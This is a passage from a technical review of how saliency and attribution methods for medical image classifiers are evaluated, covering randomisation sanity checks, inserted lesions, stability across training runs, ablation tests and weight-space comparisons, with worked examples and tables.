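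LRP-αβ's behaviour fits a tendency to highlight edges, which don't change when the colours are inverted. This supports Siegel and colleagues' first explanation for its high scores around the ventricles.

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues had networks tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs. In one training set, they darkened the whole image for half of the animals and brightened it for half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this set had an AUROC of 96.8 when the test images followed the same pattern and 64.3 when brightness was unrelated to the answer, so they had relied heavily on brightness.

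The researchers split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much of the importance went to lightness. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. The exception, Deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright images, but only for networks that had learned to rely on brightness. This is again what would be expected from the formulas, since Deconvolution doesn't multiply by pixel values.

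### Can both studies be right?

Clark and colleagues didn't test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so their results don't directly contradict the advice to use SmoothGrad. The conflict is more direct for Input × Gradient, which did well on brain scans. LRP-ε, which is nearly the same method in networks of this kind, followed brightness in photographs.

Both results make sense if salience multiplies a network's sensitivity instead of replacing it. Suppose a network is ten times as sensitive to a voxel at the edge of the hippocampus as to one in another structure, and the other structure's salience triples its score. The hippocampal voxel still scores more than three times as high. If the network is about equally sensitive to two areas, the same bias determines which one stands out. A network for a corrected target may resemble the first case, because so much depends on one small region. In a photograph,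 the evidence for a cat or dog can be spread over much of the image.

The scores also measure different things. The brain-scan benchmark checks whether the target region is among the most highlighted. RIW compares the watermark with the image average, so the animal could still score higher than the watermark, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. Siegel and colleagues kept only the highest 1% of attribution scores before calculating RMA, so a watermark-sized bias could disappear from their maps.

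Even so, a good result on corrected targets doesn't guarantee that a method can reveal a shortcut. In the benchmark, the target region is usually the right answer, but a doctor who suspects a shortcut wants to know whether a bright or sharply outlined structure stands out in the explanation because the network relied on it.

Deconvolution gives the closest evidence for how SmoothGrad might behave, because neither method multiplies by pixel values. Deconvolution responded correctly to brightness but still highlighted neutral watermarks. SmoothGrad might do better, because deconvolution handles negative signals differently from a plain gradient. Running SmoothGrad on the watermark images would test this.

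### Tests with random weights

An older check for the same problem works without a ground-truth region. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and separately trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detectors, which need neither a model nor training data.

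SmoothGrad also passed, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), but its map of a randomised network looked like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. It may therefore have some preference for edges. With Input × Gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible throughout. Grad-CAM's later failures on brain scans show that a method can pass because its maps depend on the network, yet still highlight the wrong place.

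Several of LRP's developers objected to using the test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise improves the result. The test often uses a similarity index that compares the maps before and after randomisation, patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random static, the covariance is close to zero and so is the index. A meaningless map would therefore get an excellent score.

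Binder and colleagues also show that a randomised network keeps some of its behaviour. Many networks, including ResNets, have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's outputs still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Even without such connections, parts of the image that strongly activate the earlier layers tend to remain influential. Their theorem implies that if one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

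They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all. The result also depends on how the maps are processed. They cite work in which Integrated Gradients failed the test with absolute scores but passed when the scores kept their signs.

In another test, Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. It fell further when the patches were chosen by Guided Backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen by plain gradients, Input × Gradient or Integrated Gradients. This supports the finding that LRP does better on photographs than on brain scans, and the test doesn't depend on assuming that the network used the labelled object. But blurring creates unusual images, and the network may respond to the blur itself.

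LRP's developers don't seem to have published a reply to either of the newer studies, though Siegel and colleagues thank two of them, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, for discussing how to implement the method. Both studies used default settings from Zennit, a program written by members of the same research community, although Clark and colleagues used it only for LRP-αβ. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) describe the program in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* and say that LRP performs well "provided the method is used to its full potential". This suggests that one likely response is that the defaults were a poor choice for these tasks.

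Clark and colleagues defend LRP's default settings by arguing that people who use it on real problems usually have no ground truth for tuning it. Corrected targets could provide that ground truth for brain scans, but tuning LRP to maximise RMA on them would also favour settings that hide suppressors.

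## Other ways to find out what a model used

A corrected target limits where the useful information in a scan can be. Researchers have also inserted the information into scans themselves, compared heatmaps with earlier findings about the brain, checked whether a second training run produces the same heatmap, and altered part of a scan to see whether the prediction changes. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* recommends several of these checks because a heatmap can highlight a large structure while the classifier uses a scanner artefact elsewhere.

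### Inserted lesions

Researchers who draw artificial lesions onto real scans know exactly where the relevant information is. Budding, Eitel and colleagues did this with single slices of brain scans in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (2021). Images in one class had no lesions, and each image in the other had two round lesions, 10 pixels across, which together covered about 0.6% of the image. A second dataset had the same lesions on artificial noise. The networks classified 94% of the brain images and 98% of the noise images correctly.

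Plain gradients located the lesions fairly well on both backgrounds, while the maps from Guided Backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. The basic form of LRP did well on brain images but less well on noise, so the background affected the ranking of the methods even though the lesions were identical.

Plain gradients and basic LRP also marked lesions in images that had none. Budding and colleagues call these marks spurious, but some could be faithful. A network trained to detect lesions has to distinguish them from spots that look similar, so its output may well be sensitive to those spots.

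Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, put three to five lesions in every image, so that finding a lesion was not enough to classify it. The lesions were round in one class and irregular in the other. The researchers measured roundness as

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

which is 1 for a circle and 0.38 for a rectangle six times as long as it is wide. Round lesions had a compactness above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. To score a heatmap, the researchers took as many of its brightest pixels as there were lesion pixels and calculated the share that fell on lesions.

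The type of lesion was unrelated to the person in the scan, so the rest of the brain could not serve as a proxy for lesion type. Oliveira and colleagues point out that the rest of the brain could still act as a suppressor. They multiplied the lesions with the scan, so a network might use the surrounding pixels to estimate the tissue under a lesion.

The main weakness is that the lesions are conspicuous. A method that highlights bright spots will find them whatever the network has learned, just as heatmaps in the watermark study highlighted watermarks that carried no information. Oliveira and colleagues therefore compared every method with two edge filters and with heatmaps from an untrained network. Another useful control would be to train a network to recognise the person's sex from the same images. The lesions would then be irrelevant to the task, so a good method should stop highlighting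 them.

Even among the 2,371 test images that all the networks classified correctly, heatmaps ranged from very good to very poor. Networks first trained on brain scans gave better heatmaps than equally accurate networks first trained on photographs. The explanation methods may work better on the networks first trained on scans, or those networks may rely less on the tissue around the lesions. Knowing where the lesions are doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities, because it doesn't show which other pixels a network used.

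Siegel and colleagues' objection to artificial patterns matters for testing heatmaps mainly if those patterns are easier to highlight than real anatomy. They probably are, because a bright blob has a clear outline and no proxies, while the hippocampus has faint borders and lies next to the ventricle.

An alternative is to have experts outline real signs of disease. Oliveira and colleagues decided against this because experts can overlook a sign that the network has found, and an accurate heatmap would then look wrong.

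### Agreement with earlier findings

Age has no single target region in the brain, so Siegel and colleagues compared heatmaps for brain age with 17 structures that earlier research had found to change with age. They trained networks on 27,513 healthy people and computed heatmaps for another 1,172. For each person, they ranked 101 regions by heatmap score and counted how many of the top 17 were among those structures.

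Five of the 17 structures are fluid spaces: the lateral ventricle, its inferior horn, the third and fourth ventricles, and the remaining cerebrospinal fluid. The other twelve include the hippocampus, the thalamus and the cerebral cortex as a whole. None of the 17 is an individual fold of the cortex, although such folds appear to make up 74 of the 101 regions. Heatmaps that ignore the network could therefore do well:

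| Imaginary heatmap | Expected overlap with the list |
|---|---|
| Highlights 17 regions at random | 17% |
| Highlights the five fluid spaces and 12 other regions at random | 38% |
| Highlights 17 regions at random but never a single cortical fold | 63% |

SmoothGrad's heatmaps had a high overlap with the list, which Siegel and colleagues take as support for the method's plausibility, though they acknowledge that the list is not a ground truth. A method that tends to highlight the ventricles scores higher even if the network ignored them, in which case a faithful heatmap would score lower. This could affect the comparison between LRP and SmoothGrad, which disagreed about the ventricles in multiple sclerosis.

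For Alzheimer's disease, researchers can compare heatmaps with where earlier studies found damage. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, used a meta-analysis of 77 studies that reported 773 affected locations. They trained five types of 3D network on scans of 250 patients and 252 healthy people, and the best was 87% accurate. They measured the Dice overlap between that network's heatmaps and the map of affected locations.

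| Method | Dice overlap |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 |
| LRP | 0.50 |
| Linear classifier, for comparison | 0.36 |

Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, failed the test with random weights but came within 0.01 of the best score here. That test used a different network, so Guided Grad-CAM may depend more on the weights here. Still, the result suggests that a method can agree well with the literature without showing much about the network.

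A low overlap is just as hard to interpret. The meta-analysis shows which brain regions differ between patients and healthy people, and a network may use only a few of those regions to make a diagnosis. A faithful heatmap would then leave out most of them.

Siegel and colleagues cite an earlier paper from their group for the claim that up to half of explanations in practice may reflect spurious associations. An overlap of about 0.5 would not by itself support that claim, because the other half could be real signs of disease that the meta-analysis missed, or errors in the heatmap.

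### Agreement with measured anatomy

Researchers can also test whether heatmaps vary with each person's anatomy. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) describes networks that predicted age from the scans of 1,855 people aged 18 to 82. The researchers correlated the relevance in each heatmap with measurements of the same brain, including grey matter volume and thickness. The strongest correlation was with ventricle volume (0.69). The researchers conclude that the networks took many known ageing processes into account.

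The networks may well have used the ventricles, since ventricle size is a good sign of age. But two other explanations could account for some of the correlation. A method that follows edges would give larger ventricles more relevance, and a method that divides up the predicted age would assign more total relevance in older people. Researchers could check the first explanation by computing heatmaps for a network trained on shuffled ages, since ventricle size would not help it estimate age. Repeating the analysis among people of the same age would help with the second.

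Comparing heatmaps with anatomy is useful for generating hypotheses. For example, the same study found that the cerebellum was more important than expected, and other researchers could test this by altering the cerebellum in the scans.

### Stability across training runs

A network's starting weights and the order of its training scans are random. An explanation that changes completely when researchers retrain the same network is a poor basis for a claim about the brain. But Munroe and colleagues found that 62 of 75 brain-imaging studies didn't test robustness at all, and only two of the other 13 compared different starting weights.

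*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) proposes judging explanations by how stable they are across training runs. The study tested seven quality measures on eight attribution methods, using scans from UK Biobank and ADNI. It compared each measure with differences in local tissue, regional volumes and radiologists' judgements. Stability was the only measure that did well throughout. Many of the others had almost no relation to the clinical evidence, and their scores often depended more on the type of network than on the explanation method.

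This is good evidence that stable heatmaps tend to look clinically sensible, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful, because all three standards concern the brain and not the network. A method that always highlights the ventricles, whatever the network used, could be stable and agree with the anatomy.

A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that the heatmap from training run r is the sum of three unrelated parts:

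heatmapᵣ = S + C + Uᵣ

S depends only on the scan, for example on its edges. C reflects what every run learned, and Uᵣ is specific to one run. If these parts have variances s, c and u, the correlation between heatmaps from two runs is

stability = (s + c) / (s + c + u)

If u = 0.1, stability is 0.9 whether s = 0.8 and c = 0.1 or s = 0.1 and c = 0.8. The heatmap is mostly an edge drawing in the first case, but mostly shows what the networks learned in the second. Researchers could tell the cases apart by comparing heatmaps from networks trained on the same scans to predict unrelated targets. These heatmaps would share only S, so their correlation would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

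Even a large C doesn't rule out a proxy. All the runs use the same training data, so they may all learn the same shortcut. In the experiment that paired digits with photographs, every network relied on the digit, the simpler feature, so faithful heatmaps would have been perfectly stable. Stability would be equally high if every run learned to estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles.

Faithful heatmaps can also be unstable across training runs. If one trained model relies more on the left hippocampus and another more on the right, their heatmaps should differ. Penalising that difference would favour methods that hide it.

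Stability does not settle the dispute over multiple sclerosis either, because both groups of methods gave consistent results when Siegel and colleagues trained a second network.

### Retraining compared with altering the scan at test time

Researchers can test dependence directly by removing or altering part of the scan. They can do this before training a new network, or they can keep the trained network and alter only the test scans, but the results of the two tests mean different things.

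Training a new network on scans with a region removed shows whether the information is available elsewhere in the scans. The new network has to learn the best rule it can without that region, so its score doesn't show how the original network worked. Keeping the original network and altering only the test scans shows whether its predictions depend on the region.

The difference is clear in the one-factor model, where the volumes of the ventricles and the hippocampus have a correlation of −0.56. The table compares three networks that predict raw hippocampal volume.

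| Original network | R² on complete scans | R² after retraining without the hippocampus | R² with the hippocampus set to average at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the hippocampus perfectly | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Measures the hippocampus with some error and also uses the ventricles | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Uses only the ventricles | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Retraining gives 0.31 in every row because a new network can always learn to use the ventricles. Only the test-time change distinguishes the three networks. Masking corrected targets also involved retraining, so it has the same limit.

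Test-time changes have a different weakness, because the altered scan may be unlike any scan in the training data. Researchers often set the removed voxels to zero, which on a T1-weighted scan would make the hippocampus look like a fluid-filled hole beside the ventricle. A network that relied only on the ventricles might respond to the extra "fluid", and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it used the hippocampus. Filling the hole with average grey avoids this but creates a flat patch with an unnatural edge.

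Such artefacts matter less if the network is retrained on scans that all have the same hole, because it can learn to ignore the hole.

Deletion tests apply the same idea to a heatmap. Researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels first and measure how quickly the prediction changes. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels back. Neither test needs a ground-truth region, so a heatmap can score well for showing a proxy that the network used. But Nielsen, Fathallah-Shaykh and Rasool (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found that the two tests gave contradictory results on photographs and medical images. This may be partly because both tests depend on how a network responds to unnatural images.

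### Removing hippocampal volume from Alzheimer's scans

In *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher (2024) avoided blank patches by changing the size of the hippocampus. They used scans of 925 people from OASIS-3, a public study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. They cropped each scan to the area around the two hippocampi and removed everything else, then trained a network to separate patients from healthy people.

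For the editing, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and reconstructs the image from it. If φ(z) is the reconstructed image and f is the hippocampal volume in it, the method changes z along the path

dz/dt = ∇f(φ(z))

where the gradient is taken with respect to z. It follows the path forwards or backwards until the volume equals the average for the dataset. The result is a realistic image in which everyone has almost the same hippocampal volume. The researchers then tested the original classifier on these images and repeated the test for other features.

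| Change to the test images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.821 |
| Reconstructed without editing | 0.816 |
| Random features set to a constant | 0.816 |
| Average brightness set to a constant | 0.806 |
| Aspect ratio set to a constant | 0.798 |
| Volume set to a constant | 0.530 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the classifier did little better than guessing without differences in volume. The method also identified the right feature in a test where the answer was known. In that test, only the aspect ratio of an ellipse determined its class. Removing aspect ratio lowered accuracy from 0.872 to 0.494, while removing position or size left it at 0.75 or higher.

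This is stronger evidence than a heatmap would be that the classifier depended on hippocampal volume. But the images contained only the hippocampi, so the classifier couldn't have used the ventricles instead. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a network trained on whole-brain images would use.

Applying the method to whole brains would create a new problem, because the autoencoder also learns which structures vary together. Suppose that its decoder is linear, φ(z) = Wz, that the numbers in z are independent with variance 1, and that volume is a weighted sum of the voxels, f = v · x. Following the path then changes the image in the direction

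WWᵀv

which is the covariance of each voxel with hippocampal volume. Every structure changes by the amount that a regression on hippocampal volume would predict. In the one-factor model, enlarging the hippocampus by one standard deviation would shrink the ventricles by 0.56 standard deviations. After the method had given everyone an average hippocampus, the size of the ventricles would no longer correlate with the original hippocampal volume. A network that used only the ventricles would lose all its accuracy, and it would seem to depend on the hippocampus.

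Jin and colleagues also changed the volume directly in the image, without the autoencoder, and accuracy fell only to 0.772. They suggest that the edited images were unrealistic, which made the classifier unpredictable. Another possible reason is that the autoencoder had changed other signs of disease along with volume, and direct editing left those signs in place. Realistic edits tend to preserve the correlations between structures, but separating a target from its proxies requires breaking those correlations.

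### Replacing the left ventricle in heart scans

A study of the heart gives the clearest measurement of how far heatmaps can differ from what a model depends on. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, tested networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The left ventricle is a chamber of the heart and is unrelated to the ventricles of the brain.

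Researchers usually judge these heatmaps by how much of the highlighted area falls inside an expert's outline of the left ventricle. Han and Kim compared this overlap with the overlap of random heatmaps that they had processed in the same way. They then measured dependence by replacing the left ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, which keeps the brightness similar but destroys the structure. As a control, they replaced an area of the same size elsewhere. For each video, they calculated

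u = |EF_abl − EF₀| − |EF_ctl − EF₀|

where EF₀ is the original prediction, EF_abl is the prediction without the left ventricle, and EF_ctl is the prediction without the control area. If the prediction changes from 55% to 43% without the left ventricle and from 55% to 53% without the control area, u is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of replacing any patch at all.

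They tested VideoMAE, a transformer for video, and R(2+1)D, a convolutional network.

| Measurement | VideoMAE | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the left ventricle, relative to random heatmaps | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the left ventricle, relative to the control area | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Videos in which neither the left ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 62% | 13% |

The measured dependence differs threefold, although the overlap scores differ by 18%. Even in the 62% of videos where neither replacement changed VideoMAE's prediction, its heatmaps overlapped with the left ventricle 3.39 times as much as random heatmaps did.

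The 18% gap is less certain than the difference in dependence. Han and Kim used Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D and another method for VideoMAE, so the overlap scores also reflect differences between the methods. The gap also depends on the chance level. VideoMAE's raw overlap averaged 0.497 over three training runs, which is 3.55 times a chance level of 0.140, but Han and Kim report a chance level of 0.164 for these adult patients. If 0.164 applied to both networks, the gap would be about 39%, still far smaller than a threefold difference.

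Han and Kim included two further controls. A network might use something outside the expert's outline that the heatmap had correctly found, so they also replaced the highlighted area outside the left ventricle. Only this area mattered in 3.3% of VideoMAE's videos and 4.8% of R(2+1)D's, so incomplete outlines explain few of the cases. They also repeated the replacements in two independent batches, A and B, and calculated

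reliability = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B) / 2)

This is 1 if both batches give identical results. It ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, so random choices in the replacement had little effect.

The AUROC for using overlap to identify the videos in which a network relied on the left ventricle was 0.52 for VideoMAE, close to chance, and 0.67 for R(2+1)D. A heatmap that highlighted the left ventricle was therefore no evidence that VideoMAE had used it in that video, and only modest evidence that R(2+1)D had.

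How researchers replace a region can reverse the conclusion. Each video had 32 frames, and experts had outlined the left ventricle in two of them. Replacing the ventricle in only those two frames affected VideoMAE no more than replacing the control area. Replacing it in every frame had twice the effect. The network had presumably used the other 30 frames to make up for the two altered ones. Similarly, a brain-scan network could use the right hippocampus to make up for the left if researchers altered only the left.

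A small effect from replacing a region doesn't prove that a network ignores it. Han and Kim note that a network could obtain equivalent information from the heart muscle around the left ventricle. In a brain scan, the fluid and white matter around the hippocampus could reveal its shape. Han and Kim's replacement also preserves the ventricle's position, so the test would miss a network that relied on position alone.

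### Comparing the weights of two tasks

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes a test that requires neither a heatmap nor an altered image. The researchers trained networks to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from the same internal features, and compared the final weights of the two tasks using

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

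where a and b are the weight vectors. A value near 0 means that the tasks rely on different combinations of features, while a value near 1 or −1 means that they rely on nearly the same one.

The scanner classifier had an AUROC of 0.91, so the network had encoded a lot of information about the scanner. But the two sets of weights were nearly unrelated, which suggests the network hardly used this information to recognise the body part. When the researchers built a training set in which most images of each body part came from a single scanner, the weights became more similar.

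The test could give a false alarm for the hippocampus and the ventricles. Suppose a network encodes only hippocampal volume. A classifier or regression trained to predict ventricle size from the network's features would have to use hippocampal volume, because the two are correlated. The weights would point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, even though the network never used the ventricles. The method works better for scanners because researchers can choose a training set in which scanner and body part are unrelated.

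### What each test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted lesions | Whether a heatmap finds a conspicuous signal in a known place | Whether it would find a faint structure that has proxies |
| Agreement with the literature or anatomy | Whether a heatmap is biologically plausible | Whether the network used the highlighted structures |
| Stability across training runs | Whether an explanation depends on chance events in training | Whether all runs share a proxy, or the method simply follows edges |
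| Deleting the highest-scoring pixels | Whether changing those pixels affects the prediction | Whether the effect comes from lost information or an unnatural image |
| Retraining without a region | Whether the rest of the scan contains enough information | Whether the original network used the region |
| Replacing a region at test time | Whether this network's prediction depends on the region | Whether a region with no effect is unused or merely has a substitute |
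| Setting a feature to its average with a generative model | Whether the prediction depends on the feature or on something that varies with it | Which of the two it depends on |
| Comparing the weights of two tasks | Whether the tasks rely on the same internal features | Which structure in the scan those features come from |
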